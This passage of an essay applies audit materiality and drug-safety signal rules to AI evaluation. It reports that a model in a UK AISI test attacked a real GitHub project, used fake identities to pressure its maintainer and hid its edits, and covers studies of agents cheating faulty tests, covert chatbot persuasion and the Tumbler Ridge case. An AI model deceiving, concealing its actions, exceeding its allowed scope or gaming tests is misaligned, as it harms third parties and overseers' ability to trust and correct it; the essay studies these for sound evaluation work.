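In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked seven models to break into simulated computer networks. It gave them access to the real internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour.

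In the most serious run described in UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

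AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. It found no real-world harm from these actions, so a count of victims or losses would be zero. AISI still investigated at length because the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". Anthropic, the model's developer, published a separate investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny reported in *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

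The nine circumstances explain some of this concern. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service, and Mythos 5 tried to conceal what it had done. Concealment deserves extra weight in an AI audit because an examiner can count only behaviour that leaves a trace, so a model that hides its actions makes all the other counts less reliable.

The list doesn't cover near misses, because an error in accounts has already happened when the auditor finds it. Accountants have a rule for near misses, but it applies to internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent errors. Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, explains in *Assessing Materiality* (2022) that managers must judge a faulty control by the error it could let through. The error that occurred is only a starting point, and a control can have a "material weakness" even if no material error has occurred.

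This seems a better model for the GitHub incident than anything in the 1999 bulletin. An examiner would ask what the code could have done if the maintainer had approved it, and what prevented that. According to AISI, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the filters. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also made the task seem impossible within the intended limits. These are good reasons not to assume that Mythos 5 would behave this way in ordinary use. But they don't fully explain the behaviour, because the model also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

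*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then measured how common the behaviour was by putting eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and newer Claude models in 1% or less.

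These rates apply only to hard cybersecurity tasks in simulations. The newer Claude models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they may behave worse in real use than their scores suggest. Even so, an examiner who had closed the case because nobody was hurt would have missed a behaviour that occurred in most of Mythos 5's runs under similar conditions.

### If everything looks significant

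Nine loosely worded circumstances could raise almost any finding. If each applied by chance to 10% of findings, independently of the others, at least one would apply to about 61% of them (1 − 0.9^9). The example assistant also has so many users that nearly every fault will reach some children and people in crisis. An examiner who raised every such fault would produce the avalanche of trivial information the Supreme Court warned about.

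Narrower wording helps a great deal. Instead of "affects children", a factor could read "occurs at least five times as often with children as with adults, or does children more harm". If each of the nine factors applied to only 2% of findings, the share of findings raised would fall to about 17%. The examiner should write the factors down before testing starts, because someone who dislikes a finding could easily invent a factor afterwards to fit it.

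For each finding raised, the examiner should also record which factor applied, the evidence for it and what a reader might do differently as a result. The SEC staff remind auditors who discover deliberate errors to document their determinations. Written reasons let someone else check the judgment. They won't stop an examiner who is determined to raise everything, but they will make the habit obvious. To test the factors, two examiners could sort the same 50 findings separately. If they agreed no more often than chance, the factors would be too vague to use.

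The staff also don't expect companies to correct every insignificant clerical mistake, such as a missed supplier's bill, even when the auditor has found it. Under the separate rules on keeping accurate books, the cost of a correction is also a factor. The staff quote a former SEC chairman's remark that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds".

Strict written factors might have excluded the doubts about GPT-4o, because "felt slightly off" doesn't match any of the nine circumstances. One solution is to let each experienced tester raise a small, fixed number of unexplained doubts per release, say two. Each doubt would lead to a day of further testing, but would go in the report only if that testing found something. The limit would discourage testers from raising every doubt, and a day might have been long enough to notice that GPT-4o agreed with almost anything.

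### Excuses for large errors

Considering an error's nature can also make a large error seem unimportant. Munter reported in 2022 that companies often argued that large errors were immaterial because of their nature. Some argued that investors ignored the figure in question. Others pointed out that many companies had made the same mistake, that nobody had intended it, or that another error cancelled it out. SEC staff did not find these arguments persuasive.

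An AI developer could similarly argue, about wrong medical advice from the example assistant, that few people rely on a chatbot for medicine, that rival chatbots make the same mistakes, that nobody designed the assistant to mislead, and that its good advice saves more people than its bad advice harms. Even if all of this were true, people could still be dying because of the bad advice.

Companies have strong motives for these arguments. Munter notes that reissuing past accounts can force executives to return pay, lower the share price and invite lawsuits. If an error wasn't material to the old accounts, the company can usually correct it more quietly, by revising the earlier figures in its next set of accounts. These quieter corrections rose from about 35% of all corrections in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. The rise could reflect better controls and audits, as some people believe, or companies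 getting better at excusing their errors.

A rule that lets a finding's nature raise its significance but never lower it would block such arguments. Munter doesn't go that far. He thinks only that the larger an error is, the harder it is for qualitative factors to outweigh its size. He adds that although the circumstances in the 1999 bulletin can make an error material, their absence doesn't necessarily make a large error immaterial. For example, a large error isn't immaterial just because it doesn't conceal a crime.

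Under its new launch policy, OpenAI can block a model because of qualitative signals even if the model scores well, but it did not promise to let testers' approval override bad scores.

The GitHub incident also supports the rule. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated, which sounds like a reasonable excuse in a cybersecurity exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested that excuse by replaying the incident in a simulation with facts added to the model's notes. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays when 16 additions indicated that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Yet when they asked it directly in the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person.

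The researchers also asked Mythos 5 and other models whether the maintainer was real, and collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument from the answers. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The biased analyses that Munter saw from companies likewise supported the conclusion that let the companies avoid reissuing their accounts. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated.

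The one-way rule could still go wrong if people applied it to bad measurements. It should allow an examiner to discard a grader's false alarms, as in the crisis tests for the example assistant, because doing so corrects the count. It should block only the claim that a correct count doesn't matter.

A behavior can also be frequent but harmless. If the assistant used American spelling in a billion conversations with British users, few people would want an investigation. The examiner can avoid flagging such behavior by measuring harm instead of counting occurrences. But a developer could then excuse findings again by choosing a unit of harm that makes them look small, so the examiner should fix the unit before testing starts.

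A rule that ignored mitigating facts completely would discard some useful information. Anthropic has studied four other incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made this untrue. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic was less concerned about one of the incidents, largely because the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task once it realised it couldn't reach its target. That does seem less worrying than persisting.

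The one-way rule can accommodate this if it governs only whether a finding crosses the significance threshold. After that, the examiner can use the finding's nature to raise or lower its priority. Anthropic treated the four incidents much like this. It ranked one below the others but still investigated it, then had Claude review 9.2 million test records for similar cases. The review found no others as severe.

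The rule will sometimes force an examiner to follow up a finding that a sensible person would dismiss. Suppose each follow-up costs $20,000 and wrongly dismissing a real problem costs $2 million. The rule is then worthwhile if more than one in 100 of the excuses it blocks are wrong. If a wrong dismissal costs only $40,000, at least half the excuses would have to be wrong, and Munter's softer version would probably be better. For a fault that could contribute to an epidemic, the rule would be worthwhile even if nearly all the excuses were sound.

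## Adding up harms that are small one by one

After judging each finding by its size and nature, an examiner usually has a long list of faults that seem too small to matter. Financial auditors end up with a similar list of errors, and ISA 450 sets out how they should handle it.

### The auditor's running list

The FRC's version of ISA 450 and the SEC staff's bulletin together describe a procedure with five main steps:

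1. Record every error that isn't clearly trivial.
2. Judge each error alone.
3. Add up the errors that affect the same total, such as profit, or the same subtotal, such as the profit of one division.
4. Ask whether an error's cause makes other errors like it likely.
5. Do more work if it does, or if the running total gets close to overall materiality.

Take the small company whose overall materiality is 500,000. Its auditor finds that the company left out a supplier's bill for 90,000. The auditor then checks a tenth of the stock and finds it overvalued by 13,000, which suggests an error of about 130,000 across all the stock. The auditor also thinks the managers set aside 150,000 too little for warranty claims. All three errors make profit look too high, so they add up to 370,000.

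Only the error in the supplier's bill is certain. The Australian guidance on this standard, AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, suggests keeping known errors separate from projections and from disagreements with managers' judgments. The total is still 130,000 below the limit, but the auditor checked only samples, and undetected errors could easily use up that margin. ISA 450 therefore requires the auditor to reconsider the audit plan as the total approaches 500,000.

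The fourth step depends on why the stock was overvalued. If a clerk mistyped one price, the error is probably isolated. If the company's formula ignores damaged goods, every warehouse that uses it will have the same problem. The managers may then recheck all the stock and correct the errors, but the auditor must test it again to see whether any remain.

Some errors, such as a misleading description of a company's policies, have no amount to add, but the auditor must still consider them together. AUASB suggests asking whether they are persistent or pervasive, and whether several of them concern the same matter. For example, an AI developer's safety report might contain three slightly vague sentences about how the developer handles self-harm. Each could be forgivable, but a parent who read all three might be badly misled.

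### A fault in one conversation in 10,000

Suppose the example assistant gives an out-of-date rule about refunds in one conversation in 10,000, and the user loses $2 on average. This error occurs in 100,000 conversations a week, or 5.2 million a year, and costs users about $10 million a year. The examiner has set a limit of $50 million a year on users' losses from the assistant's mistakes, so this error is well within the limit.

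The examiner has also found that wrong exchange rates cost users $14 million a year and badly calculated loan repayments cost them $19 million. The three faults have little in common, but their costs now total about $43 million, so the examiner should look for more.

If the assistant learned the old refund rule from old training data, it may also give out-of-date tax deadlines or visa requirements, so those answers are worth checking too. Missing a visa deadline could cost someone far more than $2, which means these errors might be more serious than the refund fault.

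The examiner should also check how precise the $10 million estimate is. If it comes from ten faulty conversations in a random sample of 100,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 million to 9.6 million faulty conversations a year, or $5 million to $19 million. At the top of that range, the three faults would cost $52 million, which is over the limit. A sample of a million conversations with 100 faulty ones would narrow the range to roughly $8.5 million to $12.6 million, which is precise enough to show whether the combined cost of the faults already on the list exceeds the limit.

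The "clearly trivial" level is harder to transfer from auditing to AI. If it is set at 5% of the limit, the examiner wouldn't record any fault that costs users less than $2.5 million a year. This works for accounts with few small errors. But a chatbot might have hundreds of small faults. If 200 of them cost users $1 million a year each, the total would be $200 million, four times the limit, and the examiner would record none of them.

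A better method is to measure the total directly. The examiner takes a random sample of conversations, estimates what users lost through mistakes of any kind, and scales the result up to all conversations. If the average loss is half a cent per conversation, users lose $260 million a year, and the three listed faults account for only a sixth of it. The rest comes from faults nobody has listed, so adding up the list would have missed it.

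Subtotals matter too, because a total doesn't show who bears the cost. A $10.4 million loss on refunds could mean $2 each for 5.2 million people, few of whom will care, or about $200 each for 52,000 people who ask about refunds repeatedly.

### Counting people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so these small percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

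The second set of figures comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It examined how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgments that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers used Clio, the system described earlier, to protect users' privacy.

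The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In a typical case, a user said they were being followed and the chatbot confirmed it, treating ordinary technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

| What the researchers counted | Measured rate | The same rate in the example assistant, per week |
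|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 70,000 users |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 150,000 users |
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 conversations | 3.3 million conversations |
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 760,000 conversations |
| Signs that the user adopted or acted on a distorted belief | 0.048% of conversations | 480,000 conversations |
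| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% of conversations | 180,000 conversations |

OpenAI counted signs of distress regardless of whether ChatGPT had made the distress worse, relieved it or had no effect, so almost none of this is a count of harm caused by AI. People had psychosis and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis.

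To estimate harm from the number of users in distress, an examiner also needs to know at least how often the chatbot replies badly and how often a bad reply changes what happens. If the example assistant replied badly to 1% of the 150,000 users who show signs of suicidal planning each week, and one in 1,000 of those replies led to a death that wouldn't otherwise have happened, it would cause about 78 deaths a year. If only one in 100,000 of those replies did, it would cause less than one death a year. These rates are invented, because OpenAI didn't publish real ones.

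OpenAI reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail in them, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower than 9%. An estimate of 108,000 dangerous replies a week, based on 9% of 1.2 million people, would therefore probably be much too high.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by looking for signs that the risk had become real, such as users acting on a conspiracy theory the chatbot had endorsed, or sending a message it had written and then regretting it ("it wasn't me"). The last two rows of the table show these cases. The researchers think the true rates are higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. That seems right, but some users would have acted on the same beliefs without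 the chatbot. The cases also range from an embarrassing text message to something much worse, so their number doesn't measure how much harm occurred.

False alarms can make up most of these counts, as they could in the crisis tests. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 50,000 of the 70,000 people in the table's first row would have been flagged by mistake. Sharma and colleagues checked their ratings against human ones and found over 95% within one level of each other. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a human rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" would pass, even though it would inflate the count of severe cases.

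Adding the rows together would also be a mistake, since the same person can appear in several of them. Multiplying a weekly count of users by 52 may not give the yearly total either. If the same 150,000 people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total is 150,000 people. If they are different people each week, it is 7.8 million. The first case would call for helping a fairly small group over a long period, and the second for responding well to each person in a single conversation.

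### When failures share a cause

Even a correct total can be misleading about how bad things could get. Suppose employers use the example assistant to rank a million job applicants, and it wrongly rejects one in 10,000, or about 100 people. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.0001), or 10, so the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130.

Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes the assistant wrongly reject 10% of applicants, or about 100,000 people, and that otherwise it makes no mistakes. The average number of people wrongly rejected is still 100, because 0.001 × 100,000 = 100, but the actual number will almost always be zero and, on rare occasions, about 100,000. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared fault produces many failures at once.

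It doesn't take much of a shared cause to make independence a bad assumption. If *n* decisions each fail with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)).

With a million decisions, a correlation of 0.0001 raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 100. No examiner could detect a correlation that small by comparing pairs of decisions. In the example with the 10% fault, the correlation is about 0.1 and the standard deviation is over 3,000.

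Testing helps if the fault is already present. A fault that affects 10% of decisions has a 96% chance of appearing in 30 tests. But if it arrives later, such as in an update, even a billion clean tests of the old version provide no evidence about it. The examiner needs to count updates instead, and by the rule of three it would take about 3,000 clean ones to show that fewer than one in 1,000 introduces such a fault. No developer has a record that long. Limiting the damage is more practical. If the developer gives each update to 1% of employers first and checks the results, the fault would reach about 10,000 applicants and cause 1,000 wrongful rejections instead of 100,000.

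A shared cause can also concentrate harm on the same people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one good applicant in 10 billion is rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same assistant and it always makes the same mistakes, one in ten is rejected by all of them. The number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but in the second they fall on the same people, who can't get a job at any of the ten.

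The auditor's fourth step, asking about causes, is therefore even more important for AI than for accounts. An examiner could list the components that many decisions depend on, such as the underlying model, a safety filter or a data source, and ask what would happen if each failed. Separate faults can go into the total as usual. A shared fault needs its own entry that states its worst case, because an expected figure of 100 rejections makes it look harmless.

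### Cheating that spreads between agents

Failures can also be linked because one leads to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve honestly. Agents counted as cheating if they wrote code to produce the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Across 17 experiments, Vaid ran 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

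In Vaid's experiment, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Those teams might have differed in other ways, such as working on problems that were easier to cheat on, so in other experiments Vaid planted the cheat and varied only what the agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so cheating doesn't always spread this way, though Vaid tested only one Anthropic model.

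An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. An error in financial accounts is gone once managers correct it, but an AI agent may still learn from a rejected cheat that the method gets past the test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. The other 191 could do either. In large teams with nothing in the record, only 2 of 159 agents had cheated. At that rate, an examiner would expect two or three of the 191 to cheat. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the 191 that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or about 57 agents.

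Copying doesn't explain all of that rise. Some agents cheated after seeing no cheating, only honest teammates failing the faulty test, so frustration with the test, or an AI model's equivalent of it, may have played a part. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Failures that spread from one agent to another increase the total. If each failure causes *r* more on average, and *r* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) failures, including itself. The total is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, failures can keep spreading until no agents are left to fail. An examiner who tests agents one at a time measures only the initial failures and does not learn *r*.

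Early warnings lowered the cheating rate considerably. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that nobody had labelled, 20% of agents cheated. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. All of these experiments used programming problems with a test that honest agents couldn't pass, and most started with a planted cheat, so nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary work.

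### Harms too small to notice

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that harms can count even when each is too slight for the victim to perceive. In his example, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a dial a thousand times, and no single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's dial by one step. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no single torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

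Parfit thought the torturers were still acting wrongly, because together they inflict terrible pain. Some philosophers doubt that pain could grow from nothing to agony without the victim noticing at least one step. But if there is such a step, each torturer risks causing it, so none of them can use the excuse that their own act makes no noticeable difference.

An AI developer has even less of an excuse because it is responsible for all of its assistant's conversations, like the original torturer who turned one dial a thousand times. The excuse that each harm is too small to matter is more tempting when twenty developers each contribute a little to the same problem.

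But Parfit's example doesn't show that small harms always add up to a large one, because each of his victims ends up in agony. The example assistant's users lose 520 million minutes a year correcting its plausible wrong answers. That is nearly a thousand years, or about twelve 80-year lifetimes, but only about five minutes for each of the 100 million users. Someone could accept everything Parfit says about the torturers and still deny that this lost time is as bad as twelve deaths.

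An examiner should therefore add up harm for each person as well as across everyone. The per-person total is often harder to get. Sharma and colleagues warn that distorted beliefs can compound, as people make decisions based on them and end up in situations that reflect the distortion. They could study only single conversations, for privacy reasons, so they couldn't follow anyone over time.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

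Political persuasion is a good test of whether small effects build up, because a shift too slight for any voter to notice could still decide a close election. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

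Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they put people into openly persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force its users to have.

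A change of one percentage point is tiny for an individual, but among 100 million users it would be a million people. If half of a country's voters used the assistant and it pushed them all the same way, support for a policy would change by half a point, which is enough to decide a very close referendum. The experiment didn't test that. Its chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed people in opposite directions, and those effects would partly cancel across a whole population.

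A year of this persuasion might have little more effect than eight weeks of it, because the effect fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If 40% of the accumulated effect survived each month, persuasion would have to add about 0.7 points a month to reach 1 point after two months, and the total would level off at about 1.2 points however long the persuasion continued. If nothing faded, 1 point every two months would add up to 6 points in a year.

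The true figure could easily lie between 1.2 and 6, since the part of the effect that survives the first month may last longer than the part that faded. The effect could also be larger for a topic that comes up more often than economic policy. Still, these results are a reason not to multiply a small effect by the number of weeks and call the answer a harm. An examiner who claims that an effect accumulates should have measurements from at least two lengths of time.

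### Harms that weaken a society's defences

Adding up small harms can also give too low a total. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The "decisive" kind results from one sudden event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken things like democratic institutions, markets and public trust, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse.

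A toy model shows why addition fails here. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100. Ten AI harms each lower that limit by 4, to a total of 60, and then a shock of 70 causes the society to collapse. If only one of the harms had occurred, the limit would have been 96 and the society would have survived. An examiner who assessed each harm alone would therefore count its effect as zero and get a total of zero, even though the ten harms together caused the collapse.

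Kasirzadeh's argument is a good reason not to treat misinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks as completely separate from catastrophic risk, but it is much less useful for setting a threshold. Nobody has a unit for measuring a society's resilience, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to find where the critical thresholds lie. Societies also repair themselves, so damage accumulates only if it happens faster than the repairs. Almost any harm could also be described as weakening society a little, which would put almost every harm back on the examiner's list.

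The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that accumulate slowly. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because someone has to decide beforehand what to monitor and how much change is too much. For example, an examiner might track the share of people who can correctly identify a faked news video and agree in advance to investigate if it falls by five percentage points. That wouldn't measure the risk of collapse, but it would make one part of the argument testable.

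### Whether benefits can offset harms

So far the totals have included only harms. The example assistant also saves people time, explains their medical test results and talks some of them out of suicide, and its developer would want those benefits counted too.

Guidance for financial auditors is strict about offsetting one error against another. In an SEC staff example, a company materially overstates its revenue and overstates its expenses by the same amount. Its profit is correct, but its accounts are still materially misleading because readers will think the company sells much more than it does. AUASB says offsetting errors within the same account may be appropriate, but only after the auditor has considered whether more errors remain undetected. The SEC staff also urge particular care when offsetting an error in an estimate against an error in an amount that can be measured precisely.

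This rule keeps each figure accurate. If an assistant caused 52 deaths and prevented 32, the rule would stop its developer from reporting only the difference of 20. A reader who saw only that number wouldn't know that 52 people had died, or that the estimate of 32 was much less certain than the count of 52.

But accuracy is separate from whether people are better off with the assistant. Suppose it causes 52 deaths a year and prevents 100. A regulator deciding whether to ban it should consider both numbers. Auditing provides no method for weighing them, because an auditor's job is to make sure that readers can see both.

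Some people will say that the assistant does more good than harm and that this settles the question. Others will object that the people it saved are different from the people who died, and that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. European sustainability reporting rules avoid this dispute by forbidding companies to subtract benefits from harms. But those rules only cover disclosure, so the regulator still has to decide whether the benefits can offset the deaths.

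Whether the harm can be separated from the benefit often matters more. If the developer can stop the harmful replies and keep the helpful ones, the 100 lives saved are no reason to tolerate the 52 deaths. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, and the model still replied to the people concerned. A developer that made such an improvement late couldn't defend the delay by pointing to the users it had helped in the meantime.

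Sometimes a remedy can't remove the harms without also removing the benefits. A cruder safeguard might end every conversation that mentions suicide, which would prevent the 52 deaths but also lose the 100 lives that those conversations would have saved. An examiner who counted only harms would still recommend it. Benefits therefore have to count in choosing a remedy, even if they shouldn't count in deciding whether a fault belongs on the list.

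## Deciding when one case is enough to act

An examiner needs many cases to add up small harms, but waiting for a second or third case of the most severe harms may mean that more people die. Drug regulators, who have long faced this problem, use a statistical rule for most side effects, but for a short list of events a single report is enough to start a review.

### Drug safety and the single report

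Doctors and patients send reports of suspected side effects to large databases. One report usually proves little, because people who take a drug also have headaches and heart attacks for other reasons. Analysts therefore look for events that are reported unusually often with one drug. If *a* of a drug's *n* reports mention an event, and *A* of the *N* reports for all other drugs mention it, the proportional reporting ratio is (*a*/*n*) / (*A*/*N*).

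In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis proposed a widely used rule for flagging possible drug side effects. The side effect must appear in at least three of the drug's reports, and at least twice as often as in reports for other drugs, with a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. If 5 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention liver failure, compared with 1 in 1,000 for other drugs, the drug is flagged. If only one report mentions it, the drug can't be flagged, however severe that case was.

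The European Medicines Agency has a similar statistical rule, but it also keeps a list of about 60 designated medical events, such as acute liver failure and aplastic anaemia (a failure of the bone marrow), that are rare, serious and often caused by medicines. The agency gives reports of these events special attention whether or not they meet the statistical criteria.

One case can be enough to act on partly because coincidence is unlikely to explain a very rare event. Roughly two Europeans in a million develop aplastic anaemia each year. If 10,000 patients take a new drug for a year, the chance that any of them would have developed it anyway is about 2%.

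The other reason is that more people can die while a regulator waits for more cases. Suppose a drug kills 10 patients a month and doctors report one death in ten. The first report arrives after about a month, when 10 patients have died, and the third after about three months, when 30 have. If the regulator waits for three reports instead of acting on the first, 20 more patients die.

But if the regulator watches 1,000 new drugs, each with a 2% chance per year of a coincidental case, about 20 will have one each year. Withdrawing all 20 would deprive patients of useful medicines. A single report therefore only starts a review, in which experts check when the patient took the drug, what else could explain the illness, and whether the patient recovered after stopping.

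An AI examiner could keep a similar list. It might include a model giving working instructions for a step in making a pathogen, or hiding its actions from its developer. One such case is strong evidence about the model, and millions of other people use the same model. The list might also include a user describing a plan to kill someone. Waiting for a pattern would not help there, even though the case reveals little about the model, because the user may carry out the attack before any more evidence appears.

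### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI had to decide what to do about such a user in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. After an automated system detected the user's ChatGPT account, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

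On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that the attack also injured 27 people.

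OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who open new accounts, but it missed this user's second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

The word "imminent" seems to be the weakest part of the old threshold. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so OpenAI could have been right in June that no attack was imminent and still have missed this one. An attack may become imminent only after a company has banned the user and can no longer see what they write. The police can also find out things that a chatbot company can't, such as whether the person has access to guns.

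OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary writes that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI says it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria, but it made this claim knowing what happened next, and outsiders can't check it without reading the conversations.

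O'Leary also says that OpenAI began refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting. O'Leary doesn't say in the letter whether anyone then rechecked accounts the company had already banned. A company that loosens a threshold should recheck such accounts, at least for the past year or so, since the people it decided not to report under the old rule may still be dangerous.

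### What the lawsuits allege

British Columbia announced in September 2026 that it had sued OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in San Francisco. The province's central allegation is that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Victims, families and witnesses have filed their own suits. *Mother Jones* has published two articles about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The first doesn't describe its sources, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), and the second quotes unnamed sources.

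| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 and didn't alert the police | OpenAI confirms it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting them |
| Reviewers recommended a police referral and leaders refused | British Columbia alleges it; no court has ruled on it |
| ChatGPT explained how to get around its safeguards and how to improve an ammunition device | *Mother Jones* reported it |
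| One call to the police could have prevented the shooting | British Columbia argues it; it depends on what the police would have done |

If the allegation about the reviewers is true, the staff who read the conversations thought them serious enough to report. Looser written criteria would then fix only part of the problem. OpenAI would also need a rule about who can overrule a reviewer, and a record of the reasons whenever someone does.

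OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims brought by victims and families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province says it sued in California because OpenAI made its decision there. On 3 December, a judge ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had wanted all the logs sealed. The logs may help establish what the reviewers could have seen, but they won't show what the company's leaders decided or why.

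### A hundred thousand false alarms

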